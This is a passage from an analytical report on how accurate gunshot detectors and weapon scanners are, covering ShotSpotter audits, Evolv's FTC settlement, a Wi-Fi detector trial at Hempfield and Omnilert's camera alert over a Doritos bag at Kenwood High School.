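The 97% figure comes from SoundThinking's own records, which the company commissioned a consulting firm to check. The results appear in Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) and Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023). For 2022, the consultants calculated 97.63% accuracy over 270,367 alerts. False positives, counted as alerts where a customer indicated there had been no gunfire, came to 0.36%.

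These records include an error only if a customer reports it, so an alert that draws no complaint counts as correct. When a customer does report an error, SoundThinking opens a ticket, reviews the incident and decides whether there was an error and of what kind. It may conclude that the customer was mistaken, or that the shot was one ShotSpotter isn't meant to detect, such as a shot fired indoors.

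Under that rule, most unconfirmed alerts count in the company's favor, because an officer who finds an empty street has no error to report. The consultants worked from counts of alerts, customers' complaints and the company's conclusions about them, and sample scorecards. They checked that the company had added up its records correctly but did not check the alerts against recordings or police reports.

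Judging by New York's records, police departments seem to report only a fraction of the false alerts they find to SoundThinking. In June 2023, New York police classified 47 of 940 alerts as unfounded, or 5%, about 14 times the 0.36% rate in the company's records. At that pace, New York would have about 560 unfounded alerts a year. That is more than half of the roughly 970 that the company's rate implies for all customers in 2022, though New York receives only about 4% of all alerts. New York could be unusually bad, or the company could have rejected many complaints, but underreporting is the simplest explanation. SoundThinking itself cites data from Richland County, South Carolina, as proof of a low false positive rate, and the rate there was around 3%.

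Edgeworth tested whether unreported errors inflated the accuracy rate. When it removed the tenth of customers that reported errors least often, accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point, for instance from 97.39% to 96.65% in 2019. The change was also under a point when it assumed that those customers reported errors as often as the customer at the 10th percentile and that every added report was valid. Tests with other cutoffs for the quality of feedback never gave a rate significantly different from 97%.

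These tests show that a few customers who rarely report errors are not distorting the average, but they would not detect underreporting by all customers. If every police department reported only one in ten of its false alerts, the true rate of false alerts would be 3.6%, and excluding the departments that report least would barely change the result. The customer at the 10th percentile is also a weak benchmark, since nine-tenths of customers complain more often. A comparison with a few departments that agreed to report every unfounded alert for a year would be more informative.

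When the New York audit came out, a company spokesperson responded with the 97% figure, according to ASIS International's *NYPD Officers Responding Unconfirmed Gunshots*. The 0.5% false positive rate on SoundThinking's website is likewise based on complaints rather than a test. In another letter, SoundThinking wrote that it is "contractually committed to a 90% accuracy rate" but that its actual rate is 97%. The seven-point difference doesn't show that the company beats its target, because New York's score leaves out false alerts and the company's figure includes them when customers complain.

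### What the auditors counted

The New York auditors started from what officers found at the scene. Of the 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed 122 as shootings, classified 47 as unfounded and could not confirm the other 771. Let u be the share of the unconfirmed alerts that were real gunfire. Then:

precision = (122 + 771u) / 940

The precision was 13% if none of the unconfirmed alerts were gunfire, 54% if half were, and 95% if all were. The police records are consistent with every value in that range, so they can't settle a dispute between a critic who says most alerts are false and a company that says almost none are.

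June was a fairly typical month. Police confirmed 20% of alerts in July 2022, 17% in September 2022, and 8% to 13% in each month from January through June 2023.

Both ends of the range are slightly uncertain. Police may treat an alert as confirmed because someone called 911, and callers, like sensors, can mistake firecrackers for gunfire. There were 911 calls for 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings, and the auditors didn't say how many of those were confirmed by a call alone, so the true minimum could be somewhat below 13%. The maximum could be too low, because officers may have wrongly called some alerts unfounded. But unless they were wrong about nearly all of the 47, precision in New York that month was well below the 99.6% that the company's complaint records imply.

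The comptroller at the time, Brad Lander, did not always keep unconfirmed and unfounded alerts apart. In the 2025 announcement, Lander spoke of "false positives" that send officers out to "car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time". That figure adds the 82% of alerts that were unconfirmed to the 5% that were unfounded. Lander's own auditors had established a harmless cause only for the 5%. (Lander refused to register the contract renewal for a procedural reason, an extra one-year option that the original contract did not allow, and said the audit played no part in the decision.)

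Chicago's Office of Inspector General used a different measure, whether the police response to an alert produced evidence of a gun crime. It found that 4,556 of the 50,176 alerts from January 2020 through May 2021 did. That is 9.1% if the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome are counted as producing no evidence, and 10.9% of the remaining 41,830 if they are excluded. If all 8,346 had produced evidence, which is very unlikely, the share would have been 26%.

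The records include another 8,379 events that dispatchers marked as duplicates, mostly because one incident can trigger several alerts. The inspector general kept them because some matched records of police stops. Removing them would raise the 9.1% figure only to 10.9% at most.

A gun crime is also a loose proxy for a gunshot. The 4,556 cases include 1,622 of reckless firearm discharge, which closely match what the sensors are supposed to detect, but also 239 of unlawful handgun possession, which officers can find where nobody has fired a gun. The inspector general left out 766 cases of damage to vehicles or property, some of which may have involved bullet holes. The largest group by far, 29,480 alerts, ended with the code "other police service", which doesn't indicate whether there was a shot.

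Lawyers at the MacArthur Justice Center got a similar result from the same kind of data. In a brief supporting Michael Williams, the Chicago murder defendant, they reported that 85.6% of police responses to alerts led to no criminal case report of any kind.

Cook and Soliman's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (2024) studied a one-year pilot in Durham, North Carolina, in which ShotSpotter produced 1,416 reports. Axios' *How ShotSpotter did in Durham during its one-year pilot* (2024) reported that 91% of the 825 alerts without a related 911 call did not result in a crime report.

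In Fayetteville, the Wilson Center for Science and Justice used a more generous definition, counting an alert as confirmed if officers recorded any evidence, victim, witness, arrest or case number. By that definition, police confirmed 320 of 975 alerts, or 33%. They confirmed 67.2% of the alerts that came with a 911 call and 23.7% of those that didn't.

The table shows how each measure treats the outcomes that people argue about.

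| Measure | Result | An unfounded alert | An unconfirmed alert | A missed shooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's contract score | 84% (Manhattan, January 2022) | Raises the score | Raises the score | Lowers the score if police confirm it |
| Edgeworth's accuracy rate | 97.63% (all customers, 2022) | Lowers the rate if the customer complains and the company agrees | Counts as correct without a complaint | Lowers the rate if the customer complains and the company agrees |
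| New York auditors' confirmed share | 13% (June 2023) | Lowers the share | Lowers the share | No effect |
| Chicago inspector general's gun-crime share | 9.1% or 10.9% (2020–2021) | Lowers the share | Lowers the share | No effect |
| Wilson Center's confirmed share | 33% (Fayetteville, 2023–2025) | Lowers the share | Lowers the share | No effect |

### When police find nothing

In its response to New York's audit, SoundThinking said that "the absence of evidence of a shooting isn't evidence of absence". It gave many reasons why police might find no evidence of a real shooting. Revolvers don't eject their casings, and a gun fired from inside a car may drop its casings on the floor. Shooters may pick up casings because they know investigators can trace them, and they rarely stay to be arrested. Most shots don't hit anyone, people who are hit may leave if they are involved in crime themselves,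 and witnesses often refuse to talk.

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) made several of the same points. It added that most alerts arrive in the evening or early morning, when officers can't easily search the ground or get footage from private cameras. It also said that detectives follow up on the overwhelming majority of alerts and may confirm some of them later. The department doesn't track those later confirmations, so their number is unknown.

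These are good reasons not to treat an unconfirmed alert as false, but the slogan goes too far. Finding nothing is evidence against a shooting, and its strength depends on how often police find traces after real gunfire. If they find traces 90% of the time, it is strong evidence, but if they find them only 10% of the time, it is very weak.

Fayetteville's data allow a rough estimate of that percentage. If every alert with a matching 911 call was real gunfire, since both a person and the sensors reported it, then police found evidence of 67.2% of those real shootings. If they would find evidence equally often after gunfire that nobody called about, the 23.7% confirmation rate for alerts without a call would mean that about 35% of those alerts were real (23.7 divided by 67.2). Counting only shell casings, which police recovered after 52.5% of alerts with a call and 16.5% of alerts without one,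 gives a similar 31%. Treating all the alerts with calls and 35% of the others as real puts ShotSpotter's precision in Fayetteville at about 49%.

That estimate is probably too low, because unreported gunfire is likely to be briefer and leave fewer traces. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice notes that many of the alerts without calls involved only a few rounds, or sounds the company had labeled only "probable gunfire". If unreported shootings were half as likely as reported ones to leave traces, about 71% of the alerts without calls would be real, and the overall precision would be about 77%. Both estimates would fall if some of the alerts with calls were fireworks that the caller also mistook for gunfire. The company's argument could therefore plausibly explain a large part of the unconfirmed alerts in Fayetteville, but explaining nearly all of them would require quite favorable assumptions.

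A comparison with 911 calls also somewhat favors the company. Police wrote an incident report after 17.8% of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter alerts that had no matching call, and after 18.0% of 911 calls about gunfire that had no matching alert, so most calls didn't lead to a report either. However, the researchers found a matching case in the city's public data on crimes against persons for only 1.5% of the alerts, compared with 5.8% of the calls. Neither comparison is like for like, because the calls came from all over the city and the alerts from three small zones, and people may be more likely to call when somebody is hurt.

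SoundThinking's *Evaluation of Duke Law Study on Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* correctly objects that the researchers relied on proxies for confirmation, which they acknowledged. But the company makes the opposite mistake to Lander's. Of 964 alerts, 752 had no matching 911 call, and the company describes all 752 as "occurrences of gunfire" that police would otherwise have known nothing about, even though police found no evidence after most of them.

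The same assumption, that every alert is gunfire, can affect the company's claim that about 80% of gunfire goes unreported to 911, because each false alert adds an unreported shooting to the total. A city with 200 shootings, all reported, and 800 false alerts that nobody calls about would appear to have 80% unreported gunfire. One widely cited source for such figures is a Brookings Institution study that used ShotSpotter data and found 911 calls for only 12.4% of shooting incidents in Washington, D.C.

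Much gunfire surely goes unreported. But if the company's figure is right, it also means that ShotSpotter's contract score overstates its accuracy, because police can rarely tell the company about a missed shot that nobody reported. Suppose that 75% to 80% of gunfire is unreported and that ShotSpotter misses it as often as it misses reported gunfire. The 20 known failures in Manhattan in January 2022 would then imply 80 to 100 in total. Even if all 102 alerts were for real gunfire, ShotSpotter would have detected only 50% to 56% of it.

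SoundThinking also sent the comptroller five recordings from New York alerts that police never confirmed, and said that even an untrained listener could easily tell they were gunshots. The recordings show that some unconfirmed alerts are probably real, which hardly anyone disputes, but five examples chosen by the company can't be used to estimate how many.

SoundThinking's *Misinformation in the NYC Comptroller's Report* argues that a sophisticated department like the NYPD wouldn't waste time and money on a system that produced mostly false positives. That argument would be more persuasive if the department had measured its false positives. According to the New York City Comptroller, the NYPD has the data to calculate the share of alerts it confirms, but doesn't calculate or publish it.

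### Data that would narrow the range

New York could start by recording what police learn about an alert after the first officers leave. If detectives later find video of a shooting, the alert should move from unconfirmed to confirmed. The auditors recommended recording these later confirmations, and the NYPD replied that shooting numbers keep changing and that outsiders could misinterpret them. Publishing the date of each count would solve most of that problem. Cities could also have officers fill in the same form after 911 calls about gunfire as after alerts. Fayetteville's police had detailed outcomes for alerts but not for calls, so the researchers had to rely on incident numbers.

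Better records would still leave many alerts unconfirmed, so a city would also need to search the sites of a random sample of them more carefully. Suppose police return in daylight to the sites of 200 unconfirmed alerts, look for casings and bullet holes, and collect footage from nearby cameras. They do the same at the sites of 200 known shootings, ignoring the evidence they already had. If they find traces at 30% of the unconfirmed alerts and 75% of the known shootings, about 40% of the unconfirmed alerts were real. With New York's numbers for June 2023, the precision would be about 46%, give or take roughly 7 points. The 400 searches could therefore narrow the range of possible precision from 82 points to about 15, but the known shootings would need to resemble the unconfirmed ones in the number of rounds and the kind of place.

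Changing the contract formula would be easier. The NYPD told the auditors that it was open to a better standard but that nobody had recommended one. One option is to leave unfounded alerts in the denominator and remove them from the numerator. If 5 of Manhattan's 102 alerts in January 2022 had been unfounded, the score would have been 97/122, or 80%. Sending 78 more alerts about firecrackers would then have lowered the score to 49% if police had identified them as firecrackers, instead of raising it to 90% as under the existing formula. The company would have a reason to avoid false alerts, though the police would have to label alerts as unfounded honestly and consistently.

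Chicago could build such checks into its planned test of gunshot detection by requiring a random sample of follow-up searches. It could set this requirement before it installs any sensors, when no vendor has a score to defend.

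## Weapon scanners at school and venue entrances

Police often can't find out whether a gunshot alert was real, but a guard at a school entrance can check most scanner alerts by opening the backpack. Schools with scanners therefore know a lot about false alarms but much less about missed weapons, because guards have no reason to search students who pass without an alert. A school may learn that its scanner missed a knife only if someone uses it, as happened in 2022 at a school with Evolv Express, the best known of the newer scanners.

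### How a scanner senses metal

People walk between two towers that produce a weak, constantly changing electromagnetic field. The field drives small circulating currents through any metal it meets, and these currents create their own field, which sensors in the towers detect. Steel also becomes briefly magnetized, which adds to the signal. Plastic, cloth and paper have almost no effect. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) quotes the FTC's complaint against Evolv: "the only things that Express scanners detect are metallic".

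An ordinary walk-through metal detector relies on the same effect. The simplest kind sounds an alarm when the total disturbance passes a threshold. A bunch of keys can set it off, so visitors have to empty their pockets first. Evolv's software is meant to identify the kind of object that caused the disturbance. Steel and aluminum distort the field differently, and a large object distorts it more than a small one. A steel tube responds more strongly when the field runs along it than across it, so readings from several directions can indicate whether an object is long or compact. Evolv's exact method may differ from this outline.

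A low-frequency field can't resolve the outline of a trigger or a grip, so the software has to classify the object from a rough profile. It looks for metal cylinders because guns have barrels, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York group that campaigns against police surveillance. The shaft of an umbrella, the metal parts of a three-ring binder and the hinge of a Chromebook, the laptop that many schools issue, can look like barrels too. Blad reports that spiral notebooks, instrument cases and water bottles also cause frequent false alarms. In a packed bag, the signals from several such objects overlap.

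A scanner can miss a knife because a knife is a thin strip of steel, with no tube like a gun barrel, and may contain less metal than a water bottle. Its profile can be closer to that of the keys and coins the scanner is supposed to ignore. A threshold low enough to catch most knives will also flag many stationery items.

Evolv (2026) concedes in a customer brochure that a scanner tuned to ignore laptops "may also miss certain types of weapons". The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project goes further, claiming that the scanner is designed to miss some handguns to keep false alarms down. Any useful threshold lets some weapons through, so the more important questions are how many get through and whether the school knows.

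### The price of a more sensitive setting

Evolv Express has seven sensitivity levels, from A to G. The brochure gives alert rates from one school, which ran its scanner at level D in 2024 and had students pass their laptops around it. About 5% of people set it off. Evolv estimates that the rate would have been 27% at level E, 43% at F and 60% at G. Since hardly anyone carries a weapon into a school, nearly all of these alerts would have been false.

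Searches at the higher settings would overwhelm most entrances. Daniel Castagna, a Pennsylvania superintendent, told Reese (2025) that a high school may have to get 1,000 students through one or two doors in 20 to 25 minutes (*Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector*). The table uses Evolv's rates and assumes that 1,000 students arrive within 25 minutes and each search takes half a minute.

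| Sensitivity | Alert rate, bags carried through the scanner | Alerts per 1,000 students | Guards needed for searches | Alert rate, bags on an X-ray belt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5% | 50 | 1 | 1% (estimate) |
| E | 27% (estimate) | 270 | 6 | 2% |
| F | 43% (estimate) | 430 | 9 | 6% |
| G | 60% (estimate) | 600 | 12 | 16% (estimate) |

The last column comes from the following school year, when the school put bags through eXpedite, Evolv's X-ray machine, and ran the scanner at levels E and F. The drop is large, but the school also switched to a newer generation of the scanner, so the X-ray machine may have caused only part of it. The X-ray machine also raises its own alerts, and Evolv has no figures for those, so the total number of searches is unknown. The brochure doesn't report how many more weapons the scanner finds at level F than at level D, though finding more weapons is the reason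 for raising the level.

Evolv describes false alerts as "evidence that the system is looking for weapons rather than letting anything through". They are very weak evidence, because a scanner that raised alerts at random would also produce them.

### Speed and staffing compared with a metal detector

Evolv's main selling point was that visitors could keep walking. The company advertised screening without "stopping, removing coats or backpacks, or emptying pockets", and labor costs 70% below those of metal detectors. According to Truth in Advertising, a nonprofit that monitors marketing claims, Evolv also advertised screening "10X faster than metal detectors" and later changed this to "up to 10X faster".

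The speed advantage is plausible at a stadium, where most people carry a phone, keys and perhaps a small bag. Schools are harder because every student may arrive with a laptop and a binder. Charlotte-Mecklenburg schools in North Carolina have students hold their Chromebooks above their heads as they pass. The Granite School District in Utah sends laptops through on a conveyor, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*, and a parent there said the lines had sometimes made her children late for class.

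Like Evolv's scanner, OpenGate, a walk-through detector from CEIA USA, lets students keep their backpacks on but has trouble with laptops. When the Hempfield Area School District in Pennsylvania first tried it, families received a letter asking students to take out their laptops and bring plastic water bottles instead of metal ones, TribLive reported. Hempfield bought 12 OpenGate units in 2024 for $114,500, about $9,500 each. EFF puts a typical Evolv contract at tens of thousands of dollars a year, five times the cost of traditional metal detectors.

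Staff can cost far more than the scanners. The Granite school district pays $280,000 for a four-year lease, or $70,000 a year, and another $250,000 a year for security guards, who account for about 78% of the combined annual cost. The district called staffing its "biggest pain point". Salt Lake City's school board stopped paying for dedicated staff after a year, leaving one high school to run its scanners with existing employees.

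Employing fewer staff is risky with either kind of device, because an alarm helps only if someone responds properly. In April 2024 a Dallas student walked through ordinary metal detectors and later that day shot a classmate in the thigh. School police blamed human error.

### The Federal Trade Commission's case

Evolv's early marketing implied that its scanners would rarely miss a weapon. Peter George, then its chief executive, said in 2021 that the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", the BBC reported. According to a timeline in *How Evolv's Marketing Slogans Deceived The Public Across 5 Years* (2024), by IPVM, a publication that covers security equipment, Evolv advertised weapons-free zones in 2022, "Safe Zones" later that year and "Safer Zones" in 2023.

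The FTC filed its complaint in November 2024, along with a settlement Evolv had already signed. By then more than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners, and schools made up half of the company's business. The FTC accused Evolv of falsely claiming that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and outperform metal detectors on accuracy, speed and labor costs. According to Gizmodo, the complaint also describes a scanner that missed an off-duty police officer's gun but flagged a student's lunchbox.

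Louisville Public Media (2023) reported that the October 2022 stabbing took place at Thomas R. Proctor High School in Utica, New York, and that the victim sued Evolv a year later. Utica's superintendent at the time told the BBC that the scanner "truly, truly does not find knives". NBC Chicago reported that the district canceled its contract.

Before canceling, the school turned the sensitivity up, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. Two documents besides the FTC's announcement support reading the 50% as a share of the people who walked through, not of the alerts. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarizes the complaint as alleging that "the false positive rate" climbed as high as 50% at higher settings, and that term normally means a share of harmless cases. Evolv's estimates of 43% and 60% for its two highest settings are shares of everyone scanned, and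 50% falls between them.

If the 50% false alarm rate was double the earlier rate, as KSL reported, the scanner had already been flagging about a quarter of harmless entries. The school may therefore have been tolerating many false alarms when the knife got through.

In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting meant to catch more knives. It warned customers that the scanner would still miss some knives, that false alarms would increase and that they might need more staff. It also advised schools to divert harmless items by hand or on conveyor belts. The FTC notes in its complaint that this makes the product more like a traditional metal detector, which costs less.

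The complaint's second count concerns a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, which Evolv had advertised as "fully independent". The FTC alleged that Evolv helped design the test, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report and sponsored luncheons at its conferences. According to Truth in Advertising, a private version of the report found that the scanner missed large knives 42% of the time and certain pistols 8% of the time. The testers recommended full transparency with potential customers.

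A school's procedure can make such misses more likely. Louisville Public Media reported that under a policy Kentucky's Jefferson County Public Schools discussed in 2023, staff may ask a student who sets off the scanner to walk through again, and may do a pat-down if the alarm repeats. If the scanner detects a large knife on 58% of passes, as in the test, and each pass is independent, the knife would set off two alarms in a row only 34% of the time. A binder would probably set off the scanner both times, because its metal would pass through in much the same position.

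### What the settlement changed

A federal magistrate judge approved the settlement on December 5, 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), forbids Evolv from making misleading or unsupported claims about how well its products detect weapons, how often they raise false alarms, how fast they are and how much labor they save. Evolv must have "Competent and Reliable Evidence" for each claim, meaning tests or studies that qualified people carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts. Evolv may still make any claim it can support, so EFF overstated the order's reach when it described it as blocking "any representations" on these subjects.

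Some school customers also got 60 days to cancel their contracts without owing further fees. The right covered schools that signed between April 1, 2022, and June 30, 2023, except those that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more units, or added units more than 45 days after starting. Eligible schools made up about 8% of Evolv's customers, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. All five commissioners voted for the settlement, but Melissa Holyoak dissented from the right to cancel because she thought it exceeded the FTC's legal powers.

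In the order, Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Mike Ellenbogen, its interim chief executive, said that the company had admitted no wrongdoing and paid no money, that the case was about "past marketing language", and that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". The last point is hard to reconcile with Ferguson's summary of the complaint, which alleges that Express failed to reliably detect guns and knives at average settings. Ellenbogen is right that the settlement restricts what Evolv can say about the scanner but leaves the company free to sell it.

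Evolv's claims in 2026 are more modest. The brochure says that cluttered bags cause more alerts and recommends putting them on the X-ray belt, but it still presents Express as a product that many venues can use on its own. The brochure's alert rates are among the most detailed available, but they come from the vendor and cover one school, so they can't replace an independent test.

### New York's subway pilot

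The New York police pilot of 2024 was too small to measure how well the scanners find guns. It turned up 12 knives and no guns in 2,749 scans. The Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who can't afford a lawyer, called the pilot "objectively a failure" because of the false positives, StateScoop reported.

The TSA finds guns on about one in 135,000 airline passengers. If subway riders carried guns at that rate, 2,749 scans would include an average of 0.02 guns, and a perfect scanner would have found no guns in 98% of such pilots. Riders may well carry guns more often than that, but even at one gun per 10,000 people, the pilot would most likely have found none. The result therefore can't show whether the scanners catch or miss guns.

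The pilot provides useful evidence about false alarms. Counting the knives, 4.7% of scans led to an alert, close to the 5% that Evolv reports for a school at level D. Subway riders carry laptops and umbrellas too, and a station at rush hour has far more people than a school. At 4.7%, a station with 10,000 riders an hour would need to search 470 of them.

### Why most schools kept their scanners

The strongest argument for the scanners is that they find weapons. Police in Nashville arrested a 17-year-old student in March 2026 after a detector picked up a loaded handgun in his backpack, according to Blad. Upper Darby High School, near Philadelphia, found brass knuckles and a knife on its first day with Evolv scanners, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A new weapons detection system at Upper Darby schools found brass knuckles* (2024). Evolv has claimed that its scanners have "detected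 and stopped" more than 355,000 weapons since 2022.

Finding a loaded gun in a school is worth many wasted searches. But a handgun is a large piece of metal, and an ordinary metal detector would probably have found the one in Nashville too, so the find is better evidence for screening students than for choosing an expensive scanner. The number of wasted searches can also be very large. Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* reports that an NBC 5 investigation in Chicago counted more than 85,000 false alarms on laptops and five detected knives between August 2023 and April 2024, or more than 17,000 laptop alarms per knife.

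Scanners may also deter students from bringing weapons. Granite called its scanners an "effective deterrent" and reported a "strong correlation" between their arrival and a drop in weapons on campus. Deterrence could explain the drop, because if students had kept carrying weapons as before, a new scanner should have found more of them, at least at first. But the school would also find fewer weapons if students learned to use another door or to hold their bags where the scanner works badly. One Granite parent believed that "anything can get in" if students held their backpacks lower. A comparison with similar schools that didn't buy scanners would help distinguish these explanations, particularly if it counted weapons found by other means, such as tips from students.

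Only five of the 65 districts that could cancel under the settlement asked to, which Evolv advertised as 92% of eligible customers choosing to stay. The figure is more impressive than it looks because the order excluded many of the customers most likely to be satisfied, such as those who had tried the scanner before buying it or had returned to buy more. Lawrence Fernandez, safety director of Madera Unified School District, told Hunterbrook for its article *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* that the FTC's findings meant nothing to his district "because we work with Evolv every day" and that it wanted to buy more. Hunterbrook is a news outlet with an affiliated investment fund.

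Staff see delays and false alarms every morning, but they learn little about misses from daily experience. A school whose scanner caught 50% of knives could have the same experience for years as one whose scanner caught 95%, because few students carry knives and fewer use them. A district that canceled its contract would also have had to find and pay for a replacement, or explain to parents why it had removed a safety measure. In NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action*, Rachel Greenstadt, a computer science professor at New York University, credited the technology with genuine improvements but said it still falls well short of what its makers promise.

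Schools also buy weapon scanners for reassurance. Students from Apalachee High School in Georgia, where a shooting killed four people in 2024, told legislators that the detectors made them feel safe. By March 2026 the Georgia House had passed a bill to require weapons detection in every public school, though ordinary metal detectors would meet the requirement.

Any district could measure how often a scanner misses weapons before buying it. On a Saturday, police officers could carry unloaded guns and knives of various sizes through the entrance, some in pockets and some in packed school bags, with the scanner at the setting the school intends to use. If the scanner caught 59 guns in a row, the district could be 95% confident of a detection rate above 95% for guns carried that way. The same officers should then carry ordinary school bags through at the same setting to measure false alarms.

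### The Wi-Fi detector at Hempfield

Hempfield tried a newer detector before relying on it. In December 2025 CurvePoint, a Pittsburgh company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, installed its Wi-AI system at five doorways of Hempfield Area High School. Small sensors near the doors measure how people and their belongings disturb Wi-Fi signals, and software checks for patterns associated with guns. CurvePoint had trained the system on handguns and long guns but not yet on knives.

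The appeal was that students wouldn't have to stop and the school wouldn't need guards at a checkpoint. Jamie Schmidt, who oversees safety for the district, told Reese that the system "really doesn't put any more work on our staff". Skip Smith, CurvePoint's chief executive, argued that an officer can intervene more calmly when a gun is still concealed than when a student is holding it. Installation was free, and the school board approved a fee of $60,000 a year for the first three years.

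Smith reported 95% accuracy and a 4% false positive rate in lab tests. In a school that 1,000 students enter each day, that rate would mean 40 false alarms a day. If one entry in 100,000 involved a gun, the school would have about 4,200 false alarms for each gun it caught. The system uses no cameras and alerts staff by text, email or a dashboard, so the student may be halfway to class by the time someone reads the message. Staff would then have to find the right student in a crowded hallway, believing the student might have a gun, which is much worse than a bag check at the door.

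The lab results did not carry over to the school. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the system flagged binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. By November 2026, Hempfield had switched it off instead of making it the main security system. Superintendent Mark Holtzman said of the hoped-for accuracy, "It's not near 95%". He didn't define accuracy, but if he meant the share of students the system judged correctly, it would have wrongly flagged well over 5% of students, because so few carry guns that nearly all the errors must have been false alarms.

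One possible reason is that radio waves can't show details much smaller than their wavelength, which is about 12 centimeters for one common Wi-Fi band and 6 for another. A pistol is only two or three times as long as the shorter wavelength, so a metal bottle of similar size may scatter the signal in much the same way. People crowding a doorway make detection harder because their bodies also absorb and reflect the waves. Smith blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency".

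Smith also replied that Hempfield had been "a testing and evaluation site", not an operational deployment. This is consistent with the plan he described to Reese at the start, which was to test the system until about April 2026 and sign final contracts only if it performed well enough. The trial ran months past that date, and CurvePoint now has no launch date to announce.

The district will get its money back, and Holtzman is open to testing the system again. For now the high school relies on its OpenGate detectors, and Hempfield is spending $121,000 from a federal safety grant to put the same kind in its five elementary schools, according to WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026).

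## Cameras that look for guns and the false alarm at Kenwood High School

The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, have OpenGate walk-through detectors like Hempfield's and also run gun-detection software on their security cameras. The cameras cover parking lots and hallways as well as doors, and students don't have to line up for them. However, the software can only detect a gun that is in view, and there is usually no guard beside the student to check the object. In October 2025, police pointed guns at a 16-year-old outside one of the county's high schools after the software raised an alert over a bag of Doritos in his hand.

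The software, Gun Detect, comes from the Virginia company Omnilert. When Omnilert (2023) announced the deal, it promised "a near-instant response at the first sight of a gun". All 165 schools had the system by spring 2024, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). The district is paying $2.6 million over three years, The Baltimore Banner reports, or about $5,250 per school per year. That is little more than half the price of one OpenGate unit, although the district pays it every year. The price is low because the cameras were already there and nobody has to staff a checkpoint.

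### Finding a gun in a few pixels

Gun Detect searches camera images for people and the objects around them. Such software is normally a neural network trained on labeled pictures with and without guns. It marks and scores each possible gun in an image, and if any score is above a threshold, the image goes to a human reviewer.

How much the network has to work with depends mainly on the size of the gun in the image. Suppose the image is N pixels wide and the lens covers an angle θ. An object of length L, seen side-on at distance D, then has a length in pixels of about:

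pixels = (N × L) / (2 × D × tan(θ/2))

In an image 1,920 pixels wide taken with a 90-degree lens, a 20-centimeter pistol is 38 pixels long at 5 meters, 19 at 10 meters and 10 at 20 meters. A 90-centimeter rifle is 43 pixels long at 20 meters, so cameras should be much better at finding rifles than pistols. Many general-purpose detectors shrink each image to about 640 pixels across to save computing time, which would make the pistol 6 pixels long at 10 meters. Vendors can avoid this by analyzing the full image or enlarging the area around each person, but that takes more computing power.

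These figures assume that the gun is side-on and nothing covers it. Turning it 60 degrees toward the camera halves its apparent length, and the hand holding a pistol hides much of the rest. In poor light, the camera needs a longer exposure, which blurs anything moving. At 10 meters, a hand moving at one meter per second smears across about 3 pixels in a 1/30-second exposure. A shiny object can also reflect a lamp and look like metal.

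When little of an object is visible, much of the information comes from the arm and hand around it. A network trained on thousands of pictures of people holding pistols can learn what the grip looks like, which helps it find guns that are mostly hidden. But the software can also react to a harmless object because of the way someone is holding it.

### Two human checks

Omnilert's staff review the images first. In Baltimore County, the district's safety staff then check them again. They either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, after which nobody is supposed to do anything further. ZeroEyes, a competitor whose customers include the casinos of Muscogee Nation Gaming Enterprises (*ZeroEyes AI secures Muscogee Nation gaming properties*), also has people review images at its own operations center. They typically alert the customer and the police directly, which is faster but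 leaves out the second check.

The two checks appear to matter a lot. Matthews, citing figures from Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, reports that Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police.

District staff received thousands of alerts. If the total was 2,000, the software had flagged about 50,000 objects, and fewer than 20 of them required a call to the police. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras (the district says more than 7,000), so each camera would have flagged something only about once every 139 days, which is a low rate for one camera. But if Omnilert's reviewers had been the last check, the district would have sent police to a school nearly three times a day.

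### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

On the evening of October 20, 2025, Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School with friends from the football team, waiting for a ride home. He had been eating Doritos. About 40 minutes after sunset, a school camera captured him with something in his hand.

Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image and passed it on. Blake Mitchell, a company spokesperson, told The Baltimore Banner that it "closely resembled a gun being held", and blamed the lighting, the coloring of the bag and the way Allen held it.

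The rest of the timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's executive director of school safety, a safety manager and a police department employee who works with the schools review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | Kenwood's principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
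| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

Allen said several officers pointed their guns at him and yelled at him to get on the ground. They handcuffed him, bent him over the hood of a police car and searched him. They found only the empty Doritos bag, which he had put in his pocket.

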